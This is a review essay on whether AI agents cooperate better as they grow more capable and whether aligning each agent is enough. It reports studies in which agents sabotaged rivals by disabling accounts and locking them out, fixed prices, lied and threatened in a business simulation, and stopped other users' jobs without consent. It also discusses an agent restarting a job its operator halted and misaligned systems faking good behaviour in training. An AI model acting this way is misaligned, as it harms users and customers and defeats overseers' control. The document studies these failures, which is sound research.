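*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) sets out a better test for two social abilities: understanding what others believe and want, and working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. If the two rely on shared social processing, a model's score on one should predict its score on the other better than its general language ability does.

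Suppose that, across models, scores for understanding others correlate at 0.8 with language ability, and scores for interpreting speakers correlate at 0.9 with it. Language ability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.72 between the two social scores. If the observed correlation is 0.72, nothing remains for a social factor to explain. If it is 0.85, the correlation after controlling for language ability is about 0.50, so the two scores share something besides language ability. That could still be general reasoning, since the paper's main controls are two language benchmarks, and it examines tasks such as reasoning by analogy only in additional analyses.

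### Checking a benchmark against general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) apply a simpler check to safety research in *Safetywashing*, their name for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They convert many models' scores on standard capability benchmarks to a common scale, then give each model a single capability score using the first principal component, the weighted combination that captures the most variation in the scores. They then measure how closely the models' ranking on a safety benchmark follows their ranking on this capability score.

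Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in capability, from weakest to strongest. If they have the same ranks on a negotiation benchmark, the rank correlation is 1, and the benchmark may provide no new information. If their ranks for keeping promises are 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3, the correlation is only 0.1. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely in line with capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

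A high correlation does not prove that two abilities are the same. Children's height and vocabulary, for example, are correlated because both increase with age. Newer models might likewise be better at both mathematics and negotiation because developers have improved their training for each. A benchmark whose scores correlate closely with general capability can still be useful for checking whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

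A low correlation can mean that the benchmark is unreliable. If a cooperative skill's true correlation with capability is 0.8, but only 40% of the variation in its scores and 90% of the variation in capability scores reflects real differences between models, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.48. Before claiming that cooperation is separate from capability, researchers therefore need to show that their cooperation scores are repeatable and that different tests of cooperation agree. They also need many more models than the eight in the *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* experiment.

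### Social cognition in Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Dafoe and Legg, 2026) proposes ten faculties for comparing AI systems with people. Eight are basic, such as memory, reasoning and attention. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are "composite" faculties that combine the basic ones. This is closer to Wechsler's view than to Guilford's, although a composite faculty could also involve skills of its own.

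Social cognition in this framework covers reading social cues, understanding other minds and social skills. The social skills are cooperation towards common goals, negotiation when goals conflict, deception and persuasion. Burnell and colleagues note that deception and persuasion could be harmful in some contexts, but include both in the same faculty as cooperation and negotiation. If evaluators averaged the tests within that faculty, a model could raise its social score by improving at deception. Dispositions lie outside the ten faculties, and Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring them separately.

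Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same unpublished tests to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's profile then shows what percentage of the adults it outperforms on each faculty. One model's profile can show that it is weak at social tasks, but not whether social ability varies separately from the other faculties. They also say that there are large gaps in the available tests of social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build the missing evaluations.

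Another framework, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), applies the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model to machines. It also has ten domains, but none of them is social, and understanding other minds is only a small part of its reasoning domain. A model that was very bad at dealing with other agents would therefore lose very little on this scale, though it could not do well on every part of DeepMind's profile.

### Why models may not share the human pattern

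A factor describes how the members of a population differ, and language models differ from one another in ways that people don't. Some models have about a thousand times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as others. Larger models with more training tend to be better at nearly everything, which strengthens the general factor. Narrower abilities might be much easier to detect among models of similar size and age.

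Models are also less independent of each other than people are. Developers often release several versions of one underlying model, so results from 156 models may contain much less information than results from 156 unrelated people.

The human pattern may also depend on how people develop. *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* (2021) describes a theory in which *g* has no single cause and emerges because different abilities strengthen each other over time. For example, a child who understands other people well may learn more from teachers, and then use what they learn to understand people better. A language model learns differently, and its developers can train one skill deliberately. If a company trained a model on millions of negotiations, it might negotiate far better than its mathematics scores would predict. Including a few such models in a study could change the factors researchers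 find, even with the same tests.

Whether a cooperation test measures something separate from general intelligence also depends on the co-players. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo consider whether general intelligence might be a special case of social intelligence, in which the other agents hardly affect the result. With a partner that always makes the same move, a cooperation test becomes an ordinary puzzle, and scores will probably correlate with general capability. Other skills may matter more when partners adapt or bluff. Researchers could test this by pairing the same models with increasingly demanding partners and checking whether the correlation falls.

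## Whether cooperation improves as AI systems become more capable

If capable AI systems will cooperate well without special effort, each generation of models should achieve more of the possible gains from working together. The results so far depend on which part of cooperation researchers test. Newer models coordinate better when everyone has the same goal. Strategic reasoning seems fairly similar across models, at least in well-known games. Willingness to give up a private gain has risen in some product lines and fallen in others.

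### Coordinating when interests agree

In *CooperBench*, from January 2026, two copies of a coding agent each received one feature to add to the same program. The features were compatible, but their code overlapped. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and could learn about its partner's work only through messages. A pair succeeded if the combined code passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent received both features. The table gives successes out of 652 tasks.

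| Model | One agent | Two agents | Two agents as a share of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 73% |

Agents that were better at coding completed more tasks in pairs, but the share of successes they lost by working in pairs instead of alone was no smaller. Overall, pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. (The paper gives 30%, 41% and about 50% in different places.) Pairs could in principle have avoided much of this loss if one agent had forwarded its assignment and let the other write everything.

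The researchers read 50 failed attempts to find out what went wrong. In 42%, an agent ignored what its partner had clearly said it was doing. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made claims that its partner couldn't check. In the other 26%, communication broke down, such as when an agent left a direct question unanswered. These three kinds of failure roughly correspond to understanding, commitment and communication, three of Dafoe and colleagues' four capabilities. Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines but did not raise their success rate. For example, one pair agreed exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

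Later scores are much higher, partly because researchers have organised the agents better. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 tasks as faulty. On the other 469, the best published pair without a leader succeeded 59.1% of the time, and the best published team with a leader succeeded 74.4% of the time. The paper's own system reached 79.1%. It lets agents turn repeated failures into rules that software enforces, such as requiring a review before anyone changes code that others depend on.

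Du and colleagues also compared three arrangements on 47 tasks, all with Claude Opus 4.6. One agent completed 26 tasks, an ordinary pair completed 13, and a pair using the new system completed 28. So the newer model still completed only half as many tasks in an ordinary pair as it did alone, and better rules recovered the loss without any change to the model. Institutions, the last of Dafoe and colleagues' four capabilities, accounted for the improvement.

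Tests from the second half of 2026 show a clearer link between capability and cooperation. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), agents played three games of pure common interest, and only the most capable models coordinated at the highest level. In two-player Hanabi, the best score for an agent paired with a copy of itself was 21.93 out of 25, compared with 17.5 and 13.33 for earlier systems based on language models. Specialised game-playing methods still scored higher when paired with their own type, but the coding agents scored higher when paired with an unfamiliar bot.

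Stronger models also lose less performance as teams grow. In a small test with 46 *CooperBench* tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by teams of simulated robots, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well in teams of four as in teams of two. The score of a much weaker model, InternVL3.5-8B, fell from 16.9% to 7.7%. But another small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, came first in one of the four kinds of coordination tested.

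Models still have a lot of room to improve. *CLASHarness* (2026) gave ten models computer tasks designed to bring agents into conflict with each other. Google's Flash models went from completing 13.5% of the tasks (Gemini 3.5) to 18.5% (3.6) and 20.5% (3.7), but the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed only 23.5% of all tasks and 11.4% of the hard ones.

### Strategic reasoning

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models in classic games, covering 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move. The other nine, all frontier models, played only against fixed strategies, once in each condition. Most games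 lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this.

Some of the games test how many steps ahead a player reasons. In one, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is about 33. If the others work that out and pick 33, the best choice is about 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0.

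Scores for strategic depth ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 11% of the average. Scores for coordination ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of 6% of the average. Affonso found no clear difference in strategic skill between cheap and expensive models, although the most expensive cost about 30 times as much per trial.

The models may score similarly because the games are too easy or too familiar to clearly separate a very small model from a frontier one. The coordination score also includes matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The equilibrium answer isn't always the best one, either. In the number game, people tend to guess about 37 at first, so a player who expects this should pick about 25 instead of the equilibrium answer, 0.

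Reasoning about a partner also helps only if a model acts on its conclusions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes early work on repeated games which found that predicting a partner's move did not always lead a model to choose its own move well. The researchers remedied this by having the model predict its partner's move before making its own.

### Giving up a private gain

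Affonso found much larger differences in cooperation. Average cooperation rates across ten games, four of them versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows part of each developer's range.

| Developer | Smaller or cheaper models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
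| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, 2.5 Flash 28.5%, 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Opus 4.5 70.4%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's small models and rose with each generation of Google's Flash models. Neither trend held consistently among larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

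Larger models often cooperated more than smaller ones from the same family, but they didn't always face the same partners. Claude Haiku 4.5 played against other models, many of which defected, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies. After the first round, Haiku cooperated in 37% of rounds and Opus in 68%, but Haiku's partners had cooperated in the previous round 50% of the time and Opus's 72%. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after a partner cooperated and 5.1% after a partner defected. At those rates, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds with partners like Opus's, so the difference in partners may explain nearly half the gap. This estimate is rough because partners also respond to how a model treats them.

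The last round of a repeated game shows whether a model cooperates only because its partner could retaliate later.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro behave almost identically in round 9 but completely differently in round 10. People usually cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it doesn't apply the reasoning that favours defecting.

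Results from late 2026 are just as mixed. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested two shared-resource problems. In the first, agents had to sacrifice some of their own reward to clean up pollution so that apples would grow for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B mostly kept cleaning, while GPT-6 Sol and three other models cleaned less over time and earned less. In the second, agents shared an orchard that could recover only if they left some apples on the trees. Only Opus 5.5 did much better than a greedy strategy, because it worked out that it should wait for the apples to regrow, so its advantage there came at least partly from understanding the problem. No model fully solved either problem, though stronger models tended to fail later.

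A model's partners can matter as much as the model itself. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups faced a shared risk that they could avoid only if their members contributed enough. Groups that mixed GPT-5.6 Luna with Grok 4.20 avoided the risk 95% of the time, while groups that mixed Luna with Qwen3-235B did so only 10% of the time.

### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Developers have improved many models by training them to reason at length before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether this makes them less generous. In one game, four players each had 100 points, which they could keep or put into a common pot. The pot doubled and everyone got an equal share, so a player who contributed 100 points lost 50 and gave each of the others 50.

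GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again also cut its contributions by more than half. Differences in training can't explain this, because the model was the same throughout. The content of the reasoning may matter. In one example, the last step GPT-4o set itself was to ensure its own self-interest.

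Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 one-off games.

| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Common pot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

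The drop in cooperation is very large in the OpenAI and Google pairs and small in Claude, while DeepSeek-V3 already cooperated little in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Over ten rounds of the common-pot game, groups of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models became free riders in similar games.

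Later results contradict a general rule. Affonso's study tested three of its models both with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised strategic depth in all three. Cooperation hardly changed in Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8% to 39.3%) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5% to 26.5%), but it rose from 31.0% in DeepSeek-V3 to 36.6% in R1.

Newer reasoning models also cooperate more with some partners than with others. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. On average, the models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with partners that tried to extort them. They also cooperated more when a partner had a good reputation.

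Reasoning can even support cooperation in a one-off dilemma. If Anna knows that Ben reasons exactly as she does, she can expect him to make the same choice, so either both cooperate or both defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their partner was to them. This could lead them to cooperate, and more reasoning brought their choices closer to the formal theory of such cases. Cooperation was much harder to achieve this way with more than two players.

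### Skill, training or memory

Defecting in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma is the best move for an agent that wants only points for itself. Li and Shirado did not tell the models to care about their partners, so o1 may have played correctly given its own goals, while GPT-4o may have been generous or missed the better move. Their results show that the models chose differently, which is only weak evidence that reasoning damages social ability.

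Repeated games make mistakes easier to identify. In the main version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Affonso used, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points over ten rounds, one who defects only in the last round earns 32, and one who always defects earns 14. Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the last round is therefore the best selfish play, while GPT-5 Nano, which always defects, earns less than half of what it could. Greater strategic skill could lead GPT-5 Nano to cooperate more in the first nine rounds and Claude Opus 4.6 to cooperate less in the tenth.

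Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning does, and attributes this to training. But the developer is a good predictor only for Anthropic's larger models, which all scored 69–72%. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Training is still a likely cause, since developers can change it with every release, but nobody outside the companies can test this by varying training while keeping everything else the same.

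Models from different developers also seem to cooperate for different reasons. Perrault and Wilder found that GLM 5.3 cooperated less when they told it the evaluation would be repeated, so it was probably not cooperating to get favours in return. Under the same condition, Claude Fable 5.1 placed more value on credits gained by its own copies than on those gained by others. Making its actions public had little effect.

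Models may also have learned about familiar games from their training data. Affonso labelled the moves with neutral letters, but a model could still recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma from its standard payoffs. If it defects in the tenth and final round, it might be reasoning about the game or repeating what it learned about last rounds. Li and Shirado tried to limit this by not telling models that their game would repeat.

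### What a fair test would hold constant

The best test of whether cooperation improves automatically with capability would vary capability while keeping the training recipe the same. A developer could train small and large models on the same data, then give them the same training in how to behave, with no extra practice at cooperating. Comparing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano doesn't isolate the effect of capability because the models differ in too many other ways. Varying how long one model reasons would cost less, but it would test only one source of capability.

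Comparing models would also require giving them all the same goal. Telling each model to maximise its own points would test whether it can find ways to gain by cooperating, while telling it to maximise the group's total would test coordination. If the models had no goal, the results would mostly reflect their dispositions.

The mix of partners should also be the same, and some partners should adapt to the model's behaviour. The tools for sending messages and sharing work should be the same as well, given how much difference better rules made to Claude Opus 4.6.

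Seemingly trivial details can matter just as much. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how often models cooperated, even though this left the game formally identical. The effect depended on the model and the language. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that cooperation also depended on how much history models could see. In one dilemma, Llama 4 Scout almost always cooperated when it saw three earlier rounds and never did when it saw five. Researchers should therefore test each model with several payoff scales, languages and lengths of history, and use new games that it can't have memorised.

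The eight models in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* were too few to show whether capability predicts cooperation. Studies of that question would need far more models.

Finally, most of these experiments gave models no way to prove facts about themselves or make binding promises, although the theoretical case for automatic cooperation depends on both. A fair test would offer every model the same means of doing both.

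## Whether aligning each AI system would be enough

Much AI safety research aims at intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what the people it works for want. If researchers achieved this for every system, and the systems were also very capable, research on cooperation might add little.

### Vertical and horizontal problems

Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, because a person (the principal) has priority over the AI agent that serves them. Cooperation is mainly a "horizontal" problem between several principals whose interests all count. If Anna sends an agent to buy Ben's boat, getting the agent to pursue what Anna wants is a vertical problem, while agreeing on a price with Ben's agent is a horizontal one.

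Alignment research tries to shape an agent's preferences, while cooperation research takes them as given. If Anna's agent is aligned, Anna and her agent have a pure common interest, which is only an edge case among problems of cooperation. If alignment fails, researchers look for ways to control the agent so that her wishes still prevail. Neither aligning nor controlling an agent involves much bargaining between equals, and Dafoe and colleagues think alignment research has given relatively little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment.

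Alignment and cooperation are harder to separate once agents deal with each other directly. An agent that wants exactly what its user wants can still bargain badly and lose the deal.

### The case that alignment would be enough

An aligned and capable agent has good reason to avoid a fight that its principal does not want. Suppose Anna's agent could get the boat for 10 by threatening to sink it. If the threat would horrify Anna, an agent that understands her will not make it. If the agent is unsure, it can ask her. If it doesn't know enough about bargaining, it can study it before the talks or suggest a mediator. Today's cooperation research might save such an agent very little time.

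Another argument is that alignment should come before research on cooperation. Making unaligned AI systems better at cooperating may not help people, because the systems could keep the gains for themselves or join forces against human control. Once systems are aligned, they can do the remaining research on cooperation.

This argument allows for some fighting between aligned systems. A government's AI may be perfectly aligned and still start a war if the government orders it to attack a neighbour. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni leave such cases out of their 2022 series on conflict between AIs, because the problem there is what people want. They focus on conflict that none of the AIs' principals would endorse after careful reflection.

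### When aligned systems could still fight

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni say that technical work aimed specifically at conflict is worthwhile only if two conditions hold. First, AIs must sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict on their own, and whether they do depends on what causes conflict between rational agents. Second, intent alignment must be either insufficient to prevent the conflict or unnecessary for reducing it. The researchers suggest several ways it could be insufficient.

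Aligned systems might get stuck with a design or policy that makes them bad at bargaining. Suppose two rival governments hurry to put AIs in charge of their defences, and outsiders can't inspect either AI. In a crisis, both AIs aim for peace because their governments want it, but neither can prove that it isn't about to attack, and redesigning them would take months. An AI might also be stuck with a demand it committed to too early.

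An AI could also change what its principals want without intending to. Suppose a president reads an AI's daily summary of a border dispute and asks more questions about insults than about offers, so the AI reports more insults. After a year, the president wants to punish the neighbour, a goal that would have appalled them at the start, and the AI faithfully helps.

Finally, a disaster could leave people unable to correct an AI's mistakes. Suppose its overseers once said they would "never give in" to a blockade, meaning they would put up with shortages. If an attack then cuts off all communication, the AI may conclude that they wanted it to retaliate.

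A defender of alignment can answer that a very capable AI would have warned the governments about their designs, noticed its effect on the president and asked what "never give in" meant. This is plausible if there is time, but less convincing if the governments are racing each other, since those who ignore the warning may deploy first. The disagreement is also partly about what "aligned" means. If it includes good judgement about threats, promises and what people would want on reflection, alignment covers most of these cases, but alignment research then has to include research on bargaining.

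### Reducing conflict without alignment

Developers might also be able to make a system less prone to conflict even if they fail to align it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni are particularly concerned about spite.

Suppose a developer trains agents in contests where each side has 5 points, and an agent can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of its opponent's. This move raises the agent's reward from 0 to 2 if the developer rewards its lead over its opponent, but lowers it from 5 to 4 if the developer rewards the agent's own points. So only training that rewards the lead teaches agents to give up points to harm an opponent.

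Suppose the training fails in other ways, and two developers each lose control of an AI that does not care what people want. If the AIs are spiteful, they may fight a war that destroys much of what people value. Without spite, they are more likely to divide what they have taken. Both outcomes are terrible for people, but the war could be worse.

This idea depends on timing. A misaligned system may come to understand that it is in training and behave well only to protect its real goals, and further training may then not change them. Developers would therefore have to influence its preferences before that point, through fairly crude changes to what it trains on. Nobody knows whether a lack of spite acquired early would last. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni still tentatively consider two research directions the most promising: where such preferences come from, and how aligned AIs should bargain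 to avoid locking in catastrophic decisions.

### Many people and many systems

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues more broadly that safety with many principals needs its own research. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 agenda by Critch and David Krueger, among other works, to support their claim that aligning agents with different people will not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. Critch and Krueger analyse AI risk in terms of delegation. A method that makes it safe for one person to delegate to one system may not make it safe for many people to delegate to many systems. Critch also expects companies to work on the simpler one-to-one problem anyway, because customers want products that do as they ask.

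Even if each of the ten fishers who share a lake has a perfectly aligned agent, each agent can still benefit its owner by overfishing. If all the agents overfish, every owner ends up worse off, although no agent has disobeyed or misunderstood anyone.

One reply is that aligned agents would foresee this and negotiate a quota, probably faster and more cheaply than their owners could. Hammond and colleagues agree that AI could help by searching for more possible agreements, checking whether the parties keep them, or mediating. But they warn that the incentives behind a conflict can lead people to use AI to get ahead of their rivals. A quota works only if the agents can verify each other's catches and their owners want a quota.

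Another reply is that overfishing was a political problem long before AI. It was, but AI agents may act much faster than fishers. If they can empty the lake in a week, a council that meets once a month will be too late. So Critch's argument is strongest where agents act faster than human institutions can respond.

### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues classify group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. The last column below covers how much alignment could help.

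| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want | Would aligning each agent with its user prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Not by itself, because the agents already want the same thing |
| Conflict | Partly different | Cooperation | Only if the users would rather compromise and the agents can manage it |
| Collusion | Partly different | Competition | Not if the users profit from it |

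Hammond and colleagues demonstrate miscoordination with two driving models based on GPT-3.5. One learned the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of moving left. Although each drove well by its own country's rules, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing aims that clash with what people want.

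Putting one organisation in charge of all the agents does not remove the problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers this case and warns that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", since errors can spread from one agent to the next. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, makes the same point about corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. For example, one agent might stop a job when its operator tells it to, and a second agent that never received the order might then restart it.

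Training against one failure can also cause another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents, and that this contributed to the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic had the opposite problem. After it trained Claude to do business tasks and resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a business simulation. Those behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of a later model.

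### Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports that Claude agents working alongside each other did reasonably well when their tasks were independent. In the parts of a software codebase that both groups had to search, 45 agents with a shared forum found about as many security flaws as agents working separately, for the same amount of computation.

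Building something together was harder. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. In groups of 80, Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes to the shared code but merged only a small fraction. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while working on each other's files. Every game was bad, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

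Some failures occurred because the agents were too similar. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so when one makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too. When agents had to share a system for running jobs and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

In a pricing experiment, three to eight agents with the same costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a way to talk, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

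The worst behaviour came from agents with incompatible instructions. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. In all the models tested, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, for example by disabling their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though Mythos models often locked the other agents out first.

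Anthropic concludes that coordination does not follow naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning individual agents. The claim about intelligence needs qualifying, because the newest models usually did better. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and each agent had facts the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, whichever model it ran on. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups using other models. How well an agent did by itself was therefore a poor guide to how well a group did, but the most capable model was also by far the best in a group.

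The experiments are less conclusive about alignment. Anthropic did not score how each model behaved alone and then check whether the score predicted how it behaved in groups. The sabotage is weak evidence that alignment is insufficient, because an aligned agent would have stopped and asked. Hardly any user who asked for a program in another language would want an agent to attack a colleague's account. Price-fixing is a better example, since the agents did what their instructions rewarded and the harm fell on customers.

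### An agent for each user or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing agents that each serve one person with a single agent that serves them all. It used 77 scenarios in which users shared a limited resource, and the separate agents could message each other. The table gives results for two models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

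| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Time before a software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth setting, users placed group orders for food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request. A single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as separate agents did.

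Divided loyalty explains only part of the gap. The single agent saw every request, while separate agents had to learn about them from each other. In group orders, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid before receiving the message. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 46% from rerunning them unchanged. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%, though the single agent might have improved with them too.

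These remedies changed the agents' rules and tools without changing whom they served. That supports the case for research on cooperation, but it also suggests that many failures are ordinary design problems that developers can fix once they know about them.

Agents can also achieve a good total while treating particular users badly. When agents shared the computing budget, those from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a planner might welcome interference that the affected users would object to.

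### Whose side an assistant is on

In several of Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute by holding a contest to see which language performed best. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was much better for the group than sabotage, but a user whose agent lost might feel that it had worked for someone else.

This matters commercially because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation points out, most people and companies would prefer an assistant that puts them first. Suppose Anna wants to buy Ben's boat, which is worth 100 to her and 60 to him, and each can choose a fair or a tough assistant. Two fair assistants agree on a price of 80, so Anna and Ben each gain 20. If only one assistant is tough, its user gets 30 of the total gain of 40. Two tough assistants also agree on 80, but only 60% of the time, so Anna and Ben each gain 12 on average.

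| | Ben's assistant is fair | Ben's assistant is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's assistant is fair** | 20, 20 | 10, 30 |
| **Anna's assistant is tough** | 30, 10 | 12, 12 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both users choose a tough assistant and get 12 instead of 20. This can happen even when both assistants are perfectly aligned with their users. A company that made only fair assistants would lose customers to its rivals. That may be why the Foundation suggests that companies would avoid training agents to dislike inequality unless they faced outside pressure or had an agreement with each other.

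Loyal assistants could also take advantage of assistants that learn. The Foundation's example is the two friends who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If one always goes to Stravinsky, the other is never rewarded for choosing Bach and learns to give in. An assistant could use the same tactic on another user's assistant over many small deals, without making any threats.

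The optimists have a good answer to the dilemma over the boat if assistants can verify each other's commitments, because each could then promise to bargain fairly if the other does. A marketplace could also admit only assistants that follow a fair procedure, so that no company would lose customers by offering a fair assistant. Such rules would need to cover how assistants bargain without letting sellers agree on prices, because the same ability to make and check promises would also help sellers run a cartel.

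## Whether helpful cooperative skills can be advanced without harmful ones

Research on cooperation can do harm even when it succeeds, as the example of a cartel shows. Dafoe and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

Developers may find it hard to train helpful cooperative skills without also training harmful ones. Cooperation can hurt people outside the group. Reputation systems on hidden websites help criminals trust each other, and bidders can agree to keep an auction price down. Many cooperative skills also help an agent coerce others through threats or force. An agent has to learn which messages others will believe whether it wants to sound honest in a negotiation or to lie. Finally, cooperation often depends on punishment or rivalry. A contract is reliable partly because a court can penalise whoever breaks it, and competition between groups can teach agents to cooperate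 within them.

### Is more cooperative skill good on balance?

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually leave people better off. Their first argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will often be smaller than the benefit.

But a secondary effect can be larger than the primary one. Suppose two sellers have costs of 2 per item, and ten customers would pay 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 for one item each. At a price of 3, eight customers buy, the sellers make a total profit of 8, and the customers gain 28 (the difference between what the items are worth to them and what they pay). If the sellers agree to charge 6, only five customers buy. The sellers' profit rises by 12 to 20, and the customers' gain falls by 18 to 10.

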